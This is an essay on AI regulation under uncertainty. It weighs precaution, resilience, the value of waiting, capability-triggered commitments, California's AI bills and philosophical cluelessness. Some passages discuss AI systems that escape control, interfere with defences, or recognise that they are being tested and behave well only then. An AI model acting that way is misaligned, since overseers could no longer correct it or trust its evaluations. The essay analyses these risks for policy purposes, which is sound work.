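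The review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two difficulties. The first is that Steel does not say clearly what counts as a catastrophe. He includes climate change because it could severely harm many millions of people, but not a carbon tax that would lower world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent, and the reviewer sees no common measure for comparing harm to health with harm to an economy. With AI, people would have to decide whether ten years of slower medical progress is a catastrophe. The second difficulty is that the same fear may be counted several times. Scientists might lean towards caution when they assess a technology, a government might tell its regulators to follow a cautious rule, and the regulators might then choose an especially cautious version of it. The same could happen in AI licensing if testers, legislators and regulators each added a safety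 margin without knowing that the others had done so.

Sunstein suggests a simpler way to match measures to evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and even stronger evidence might justify controls. This splits the burden of proof between the two sides. But it considers only the strength of the evidence, and we might reasonably impose controls sooner if the harm would be irreversible.

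### Extraordinary interventions and resilience

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain more fully when a government should face a heavier burden. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's capabilities surprise even its developers and that this justifies "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

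This is more useful than asking whether reasonable people could reject a belief, because it treats the burden as a matter of degree. A licensing law passed by Congress would have the first two marks, and the same rule imposed by presidential order would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and say it could give defenders time to prepare.

They argue that the heavier measures would cost a great deal and achieve little. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict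 open models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop, which is a reasonable request. (Governments once tried to control encryption software in a similar way, as a later section describes.)

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to the internet. Companies paid people to report security flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired weaknesses faster. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have more access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan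 admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They propose similar defences against biological attacks. An attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so suppliers can screen orders and governments can track dangerous substances.

This is a good case against relying on restrictions alone, but the comparison is lopsided because it sets leaky, expanding restrictions against resilience that governments mostly have yet to build. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States has a poor record on resilience, which requires many agencies and private bodies to work together. They say there has been no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. If hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended when a dangerous model is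 ready, a delay of a few months could be valuable, provided somebody uses it to improve the defences.

### Whether resilience covers loss of control

The May 2026 essay is about misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, but the best objection to resilience concerns systems that act against their operators' intentions. A company whose model helps a terrorist may not be directly responsible for the attack, but a company that loses control of its own model is responsible for what follows. In that case, the second mark of an extraordinary intervention no longer applies, and restricting the company is closer to ordinary safety regulation.

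Resilience also works by limiting damage and learning from it. The internet became safer because people survived each attack and fixed the weakness behind it. An AI system capable of taking control might leave people no chance to fix the weakness afterwards, and it could interfere with the defences, especially if the defenders used AI to run them.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered part of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that stronger computer security and better-protected infrastructure would also obstruct a system that had escaped control. They expect organisations to give AI systems important powers only after they have proved reliable in less important work, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before it could do serious damage. They also think progress in AI will help people detect deception as well as making deception easier.

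These answers work well for a clumsy system, but less well for one that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, since its good record in minor tasks would then reveal little about what it would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out, not that the risk is improbable. Their own example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. Astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they kept measuring until they had settled the question.

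The objection does not show that restrictions would work better. A licensed company could also lose control of its model, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that concentrating AI in a few organisations would leave fewer outside researchers with the access needed to study its safety. But resilience can fully replace controls on developers only if loss of control is very unlikely or survivable, and both are claims about a future that many supporters of resilience call unknowable.

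### Demands for certainty as a delaying tactic

Some people who asked for more evidence did not want it. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused the disease, and they promised money for research. Much of the research they then funded looked at other possible causes of illness, such as heredity, and they could cite each unanswered question as a reason to wait. The words "Doubt is our product" appear in a 1969 memo written at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

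Fossil fuel companies later did much the same. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately in the late 1970s and the 1980s, but the company later emphasised uncertainty in public. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, disputed the science of warming even though its technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

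The tactic works because scientists are rarely certain about complicated systems. A company that profits from the present situation can admit that the evidence has improved, say that it still falls short, and keep selling. It does not demand the same certainty that its product is safe. Some of the public will accept this argument. Sunstein cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps until it was sure that global warming was a problem. He points out in his 2006 article that politicians also have a reason to delay, because precautions cost money immediately while the benefits may come long after they have left office.

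AI companies and their suppliers also profit from delay. Jensen Huang's company sells the chips, which is relevant when he tells people to "be evidence based", but his interest does not make him wrong. The evidence for a particular number may be poor regardless of who says so. Tobacco executives were wrong about smoking because the studies contradicted them, not because they sold cigarettes. Steel complains that people who study the unintended side effects of regulation mostly use their method to argue against regulating. The reviewer of his book replies that this objection is to the people, not the method.

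Rejecting arguments because of the motives of the people making them would also weaken the case for precaution. Sunstein notes that European farmers appealed to precaution against genetically modified crops, which their American competitors were more likely to grow. A large AI company might welcome licences that smaller rivals could not afford. People with different motives can also make the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor report that opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill included both self-interested companies and scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

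Motive matters most when we have to take someone's word. If a company reports that its unpublished tests found nothing dangerous, its financial interest is a good reason to ask for the data. But when the company makes an argument that anyone can check, we should check it.

We can ask two questions to tell a sincere demand for evidence from a delaying tactic, namely whether the person is helping to collect the evidence and what evidence would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do well on the first, since they support accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research funding, all of which could produce evidence against their own position. The second is harder for them. To accept a probability of extinction as grounds for restricting AI, they want either a record of similar cases or a reliable theory. No such record can exist before the first case, and they do not expect a theory soon.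 They admit at the start of their essay that "it may be too late" by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential danger.

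## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

People who want more evidence before acting on AI assume that the evidence will come and that acting will still help when it does. They need to defend both assumptions, though in other settings these are often reasonable. For example, a patient with mild symptoms may be right to wait for a test result before agreeing to surgery, because the result will arrive and the surgeon can still operate next week.

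### The value of waiting

Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, and a measure costing 10 would avert all of it. If we never act, the expected cost is 20. If we act now, the cost is 10, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the measure is unnecessary. If we wait until we know whether the danger is real, and act only if it is, the expected cost is 0.20 × 10 = 2, which is 8 less than acting now, provided the measure still works fully.

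Now suppose that by the time we know whether the danger is real, the measure can avert only half of the harm. If the danger is real, the measure costs 10 and we still suffer a harm of 50, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.20 × 60 = 12, compared with 10 for acting now. Waiting and acting now break even if the late measure averts 60 per cent of the harm. In general, acting now costs c and waiting costs p[c + (1 − f)H], where p is the probability of the danger, H the harm, c the cost of the measure and f the share of the harm that a late measure still averts.

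We can also prepare cheaply while we wait. Suppose that spending 1 today on trained staff and emergency plans lets a late measure avert 90 per cent of the harm instead of half. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.20 × (10 + 10) = 5, half the cost of acting now. Such preparation creates *optionality*, the ability to choose well later because of what we do now.

| Policy | Expected cost if the danger has a 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
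|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, and a late measure averts everything | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait, and a late measure averts half | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| Prepare and wait, and a late measure averts 90% | 2 | 5 | 11 |

If a late measure would avert only half of the harm without preparation, preparing and waiting has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of the harm is between 2.5 and 45 per cent. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree to prepare.

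All of this assumes that we learn the truth before the harm occurs. Waiting is less attractive if the warning might come too late. Even if the measure works fully whenever the warning is timely, waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 56 per cent. For the prepared government in the table, facing a 20 per cent danger, that chance must exceed about 69 per cent.

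### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. People can still develop the land later if they wait, but they can't restore it once they have built on it. Suppose that developing it yields 1 today and, in later years, either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, with equal chances. The average for the later years is a gain of 1, so developing now is worth 2, while waiting and then developing regardless is worth 1. But if we will learn which outcome to expect before the later years begin, we can wait and develop only if we expect the gain. Waiting is then worth half of 10, or 5.

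The prospect of learning has raised the value of leaving the land alone from 1 to 5. Economists call the difference *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information we gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that planners who use only today's average estimates will develop too quickly. They also repeat the original paper's caveat that an irreversible action can still be right. If developing the land yielded 6 today instead of 1, we should still develop it.

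Releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is hard to reverse, like building on the land, so Arrow and Fisher's argument seems to favour restraint. But a regulation can be hard to reverse too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, credits the 1970s papers with the point about lasting damage, which is a reason to act early. He weighs this against a reason to wait: a policy can make people spend money they never get back, for example on filters for a power station.

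Pindyck considers a policy that costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the damage will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. The benefits of adopting the policy now exceed its costs by $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours doing so. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage rises to $30 is worth $87 million more. These figures assume that the pollutant disappears from the environment at 2 per cent a year. If the rate is 1 per cent, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the rate is 2 per cent but the government can recover 90 per cent of the cost by dropping the policy later.

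One of his results supports people who say that we know too little to act. When he widened the uncertainty so that the later damage would be either $0 or $40, with the same average, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. The timing depends on how much the government would regret having spent if the news turned out to be good. It doesn't depend on how bad the bad case is, because a government that waits will adopt the policy in that case anyway.

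This result holds only if the policy still works after the delay. In Pindyck's example, waiting ten years adds ten years of pollution, and the policy then stops any further pollution. The result would not hold for a danger that could become uncontrollable during the delay.

Both kinds of irreversibility affect AI. Human extinction would be more final than any law, since laws can be repealed, but laws do last. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 attempt to regulate home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad federal law might stay in force for years. Pindyck's case of the recoverable policy suggests a partial remedy, which is to give a rule an expiry date so that adopting it early does less harm if the danger turns out to be small. An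 expiry date helps less if companies have already spent heavily on complying, or if the rule has let foreign rivals take the lead.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does.

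In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In their main example, that probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do least harm, then in the others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only when the potential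 damage is large, and when it is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The model gives a reasonable argument for going slowly, but 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not recommendations. Someone has to choose the 20 per cent and the other inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about such values. The model therefore deals with risk, where probabilities can be assigned, rather than deep uncertainty, where they can't. It also assumes that whether a disaster is coming is fixed from the start and doesn't depend on how capable the technology becomes. A later AI system may be dangerous in a way that earlier ones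 were not, which would make years without a disaster less reassuring.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) replies directly to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which calls it "lab learning" and examines what happens if people can learn only by using AI. Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1, but also damage of 4 if it is harmful. If we would learn nothing from using it, we should do so only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. Now suppose that there are two equally important periods, that full use in the first reveals the truth, and that we can then stop. If p is the probability of harm, the first period is worth 1 − 4p and the second 1 − p. The total is positive if p is below 40 per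 cent. At 30 per cent, then, we should use AI now to find out whether it is harmful.

If we cannot stop, the damage continues in the second period, and full use is again worthwhile only below 25 per cent. Gans finds that a partial roll-out can then be best, because it provides some information while limiting the damage. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, likewise says that the case for learning by use depends on whether people can undo a roll-out or repair its effects.

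Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction almost forty years earlier. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, but biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting it down. They thought environmental harms were usually like the forest example, and that research was the way to learn about them.

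The possible harms of AI differ in how people can learn about them. Nobody can observe AI's full effect on jobs until firms use it, and Gans was mainly concerned with harms of that sort, such as automation, misinformation and weaknesses in computer security. Once a developer has built a model, but before its release, testers can check whether it would help someone make a weapon. Using AI is a poor way to learn about a loss of control, because the first clear case could be irreversible. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore say which harm they want to learn about and who will gather the evidence in the meantime.

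### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When change is easy, he wrote, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In the toy calculation, f falls while we are still finding out whether the danger is real.

Governments can influence both halves of the dilemma, though it is sometimes treated as a law of nature. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that controlling a risk takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can build at least the first three before it knows whether it will need them, and research can produce knowledge about the risk sooner.

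The early internet shows what can happen when people are slow to act on warnings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the internet's designers wrote its early rules for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about poor computer security in 1976. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program intended to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Even then, people mostly dealt with individual incidents, and many of the underlying weaknesses remained when the network opened to business.

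Kapoor and Narayanan describe much of the same history as a success for resilience. Both accounts can be right, because later repair worked but cost far more than better choices at the start would have.

### Whether waiting brings better evidence

The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, some nominated by governments, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, says that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI abilities improve in a sudden leap. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the 2026 edition adds that acting too early may entrench weak rules, which is again the problem of irreversible regulation.

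The dilemma is more serious for some harms than for others. The 2025 edition found clear evidence of scams, fake sexual images, biased results and breaches of privacy, so nobody has to wait for more evidence of these. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, it found evidence that was growing but unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months.

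Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will produce thousands of documented cases, while a system that escapes control may produce no serious case before the first disaster. If regulators demand the same proof for both, they will focus on the harm that is easier to document, even if the other is more dangerous.

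Casper and colleagues call the value of evidence irreplaceable, and argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more. Their proposal is a good answer to the demand to "be evidence based". A person who opposes even a duty to report accidents because there is too little evidence of accidents has adopted a standard that may never be met.

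Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can often tell when they are being tested, and findings from 2026 suggest that they increasingly do so. This makes good behaviour in a test less informative. If the trend continues, we could become less confident in test results even as we collect more of them.

Evidence of risk can also come from sources other than observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues point out that we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They would also count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier cases as evidence. The nuclear example makes this approach look somewhat stronger than it is for AI, because physicists had a tested theory of chain reactions and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. But it does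 show that waiting until something goes wrong is a stricter rule than people apply to other dangers.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn the idea of preparing while we wait into a programme for governments. The two authors, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to become able to regulate well if they later need to. They make four assumptions:

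1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The second assumption is close to the premise of the argument from unknowability, but Winter and Bullock draw almost the opposite conclusion, mostly because of the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts, write rules and set up secure laboratories in a week, it could safely do nothing until the danger was obvious.

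Much of the programme is about information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report the more sensitive details to a government office, independent auditors would check both, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Governments would test models themselves, recruit more experts than they currently need, help companies protect their models from theft, and share what they learned with allies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on federal rules to replace them. Winter and Bullock also want legislators to let agencies update definitions, because statutes go out of date.

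"Radical" refers to the effort. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures, and argue that a 5 per cent chance of some improvement would justify this many times over. This argument goes too far, and the case for preparation is good enough without it. A small chance of doing good has to be weighed against the chance of doing harm, and a useless measure takes skilled people away from useful ones.

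Critics who prefer strict regulation may say that preparation is not enough. Winter and Bullock reply that bans and treaties have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so these critics should support preparation in the meantime. Libertarians may object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) accepts that new powers could lead the government to see problems that aren't there, and says he cannot promise that this won't happen.

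This objection has force against an agency that can halt an industry, but very little against one that can only collect reports, because it depends on how much damage an unnecessary measure would do. In the toy calculation, preparing and waiting has an expected loss of 5 if the government acts only when the danger is real. Suppose that when there is no danger, a prepared government imposes the measure anyway one time in four. This adds 0.80 × 0.25 × 10 = 2, for a total of 7, which is still better than acting now or waiting unprepared. But if an unnecessary measure did damage of 50 instead of 10, the same mistake would add 10, for a total of 15, which is worse than the 12 for waiting unprepared. Acting now would be far worse than either, at 42, because the government would impose the measure every time there was no danger.

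Winter and Bullock consider two more objections to giving governments a larger role. The first is that flexible rules shift decisions from elected legislators to officials. Winter and Bullock would limit this by keeping officials' powers narrow and having Congress oversee them. The second is that governments might use their powers over AI to entrench themselves or punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, and they accuse the US government of having already misused such powers in its contract dispute with Anthropic. A reader of Bullock's article also doubts that agencies can build up expert staff after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the reader is right, some of the money spent on preparation will produce less optionality than the programme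 assumes.

Finally, some people would leave the job to private regulators. Winter and Bullock welcome this idea but observe that the leading proposals still require a competent public office to license and supervise the regulators.

### Whether preparation costs innovation almost nothing

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and barely affect innovation. They have some evidence for this in the case of reporting. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which about five companies would each have had to send an email to the Commerce Department every few months, and the companies asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. But somebody also has to do the tests and security work that the email describes, so the extra burden is negligible only for companies that would do this work anyway.

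The essay itself gives several reasons to doubt the claim. It concedes that publishing sensitive information can reveal trade secrets, that audits are a heavier burden than reports, that badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees leave with valuable secrets, and that onerous reporting would harm innovation. It also dismisses the problem of conflicting state rules as "almost purely hypothetical". That was fairer in April 2026 than it is now, because laws in New York and Illinois are about to join California's. When they announced the essay, Winter and Bullock wrote more cautiously of avoiding "significant costs on innovation", which is easier to defend.

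The case for preparing does not depend on the stronger claim. Preparation cost 1 in the toy calculation, but it would remain the best policy at any cost below 6 if the probability of danger were 20 per cent, or below 2 if the probability were 5 per cent. The measures therefore need to cost little compared with the harm they help avert, and a government can check this one measure at a time. The promise that nobody has to trade safety against innovation does depend on the stronger claim. An audit that delays a useful medical system by a month does real harm, even if the audit is justified.

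### Commitments triggered by capability thresholds

A government that has prepared still has to decide when to act. It can decide in advance by adopting an *if-then commitment*, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a rule could require stronger protection against theft for a model once tests show that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. People who disagree about whether any model will ever reach that point can still accept the rule, since it imposes little burden if none does.

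Several AI companies have adopted commitments of this kind, and Bommasani and colleagues describe how they worked in early 2025. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It warned in February that its next model might need these safeguards, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, set below the level it considered critical. OpenAI expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biological threats soon.

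Anthropic's decision to add the safeguards is a practical counterexample to the idea that there is no reason to act on something nobody can know. The company did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it had agreed beforehand to treat that kind of doubt as a reason to add them.

Such commitments depend on reliable tests, and a model that detects it is being tested might stay below a threshold it could exceed. A threshold also has to leave enough time to respond, which is the purpose of Google's early-warning level. A company can also weaken a voluntary commitment when a rival gets ahead.

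As of 2026, there is little evidence of how well company frameworks work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, which draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes them as more structured than before but inconsistent in scope, thresholds and enforceability. State laws have made part of the system compulsory, but Winter and Bullock explain that these laws mostly require documents similar to those companies were already producing. Companies therefore still have a large say in setting their own thresholds. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends that public bodies write their own triggers, so that a given ability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to independent review, tighter access or suspension.

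### California from 2024 to 2026

California has tried both waiting and acting. In the summer of 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The study produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, published in draft in March 2025 and in final form that June.

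The delay brought useful evidence. Companies issued all the warnings described above in the months between the veto and the final report. During the same period, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since their draft.

Waiting also kept California from adopting a definition that would soon have been partly out of date. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the $100 million threshold more or less obsolete. That overstates the problem a little, because the $6 million leaves out earlier research and the bill would still have covered the most expensive models. But it would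 have missed some very capable ones, and changing the threshold would have required another bill. Earlier drafts had let a regulator update the definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies, which would make the rigid part of the bill a concession to critics of regulation.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but they recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside assessment, a reporting system for harmful incidents, and thresholds that officials can revise. They also warned that the opportunity to set good rules might not last. Later in 2025 California enacted SB 53, whose publication and reporting duties follow part of this advice. It also protects whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock point out that this covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic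 risks, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify.

Supporters of waiting can fairly cite this as a success. The state learned something, no catastrophe happened in the meantime, and the eventual law was probably easier to comply with. But that doesn't prove the veto was wise, any more than a safe journey proves it was wise to drive without a seat belt. California also did more than wait, since the governor commissioned a study and the legislature returned to the subject within a year.

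The sequence gives less support to the idea that governments will act more firmly as evidence of danger grows. The evidence became stronger after the veto, but the law that passed demanded less than the vetoed bill. This may partly reflect better drafting and partly what was politically possible. SB 53 mainly requires transparency, so if the reports it produces reveal a serious danger, California will probably need another law to deal with it, which could take many months to pass.

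## Checking whether ignorance of the future supports attending only to the present

Ignorance of the future doesn't by itself justify attending only to the present. People who think nobody can predict the outcome of transformative AI often conclude that we should work instead on present problems, such as biased hiring software or fake sexual images. But a law against biased hiring software also changes who works where, who meets whom and who has which children, and nobody can predict where that leads. If unknown long-run consequences were a reason to set a measure aside, we would have to set aside measures against present problems too. People who make this argument therefore need a reason to count only the consequences we can foresee. Philosophers have looked for one, mainly in debates about charity, and their arguments are better than the ones people usually give in debates about AI.

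### Unforeseeable consequences and simple cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea which of our acts will turn out for the best. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of the rest of the day for both of them and for everyone they hold up. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping.

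The number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation, so such effects do not fade as some philosophers have hoped. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts the same amount at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a hundred times as many effects produce a total about ten times as large. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

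We can still choose by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities add nothing to the difference in expected value, so we can choose based on the good we foresee. Greaves calls this situation *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless. Lenman objects that this reasoning gives equal probabilities to things we know nothing about, the method that gave conflicting answers about the Frenchman and the glass of wine. Greaves thinks the method is much less problematic than Lenman supposes. Without some such principle, we could not criticise someone who was 90 per cent confident that helping, rather than walking past, would produce the tyrant, but who admitted having no reason to think so.

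### Complex cluelessness and the malaria charity

Greaves thinks *complex cluelessness* is a real problem. In these cases, we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act will tend to be better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to go to war.

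The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applies this to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticidal nets and saves a life for a few thousand dollars, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up technological progress, or deplete resources and destabilise governments. These effects might be far larger than the immediate ones, and there are serious arguments in both directions. Someone who cares about all consequences equally may therefore be clueless in the strict sense, unable to call either gift better or the two equal, although nearly everyone would say that the nets do more good.

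Friederich thinks that donors can mostly answer this worry. He separates effects that occur under a wide range of conditions from those that depend on a long series of coincidences. A net might save a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader, but we can ignore that coincidence as a case of simple cluelessness. Researchers can study the more regular effects. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich also points out that the overpopulation catastrophes that pessimists predicted in 1948 and 1968 have not happened on the scale they expected. This is good evidence about effects over decades but weak evidence about the far future, so some complex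 cluelessness remains.

### Bracketing

*Bracketing* means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common-sense idea into an exact theory. It compares options across a range of probabilities, much as Bewley does, and counts us as clueless about which of two options is better if each is better at some probability in the range.

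Their version of Mogensen's example has three beneficiaries: a child at risk of malaria, a child with a wish, and the future.

| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | The future, if resources run out | The future, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 30 per cent after the gift to the wish charity, and anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent after the gift to the malaria charity. The wish gift is therefore worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If p is the probability that resources run out after the malaria gift, that gift is worth 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p), or 60 − 150p. This is 15 if p is 30 per cent and −60 if it is 80 per cent. Since 6 lies between these values, we can't say which gift is better overall. Kollin and colleagues then set the future aside, and the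 malaria gift is better because it is worth 10 and the wish gift is worth 1.

They consider two ways of deciding what to set aside. *Bottom-up bracketing* looks at each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom we can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. *Top-down bracketing* looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which we can say which option is better, and gives a verdict if the results for these groups do not conflict.

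Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can give different answers. Suppose plan A saves 10 people in one of two towns and one person elsewhere, while plan B saves 20 people in the other town, but we have no idea which town is which. Plan A saves 11 people in total and plan B saves 20, but we can't say which plan is better for either town on its own. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores both towns and favours plan A because of the one person elsewhere. Top-down bracketing counts the towns together and favours plan B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason. It is also the better version for AI, because we may be confident that a safety rule would prevent some accidents without being able to say whom it would save.

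The numbers in the paper's charity example contain a slip. The future is worth 5 after the wish gift and between −70 and 5 after the malaria gift, so the wish gift is at least as good for the future at every probability in the range, and better at nearly all of them. By the paper's definition, then, we are not clueless about the future and cannot set it aside. The malaria charity is better for the two children taken together, while the wish charity is better for the future and the child with the wish taken together, so top-down bracketing gives no verdict.

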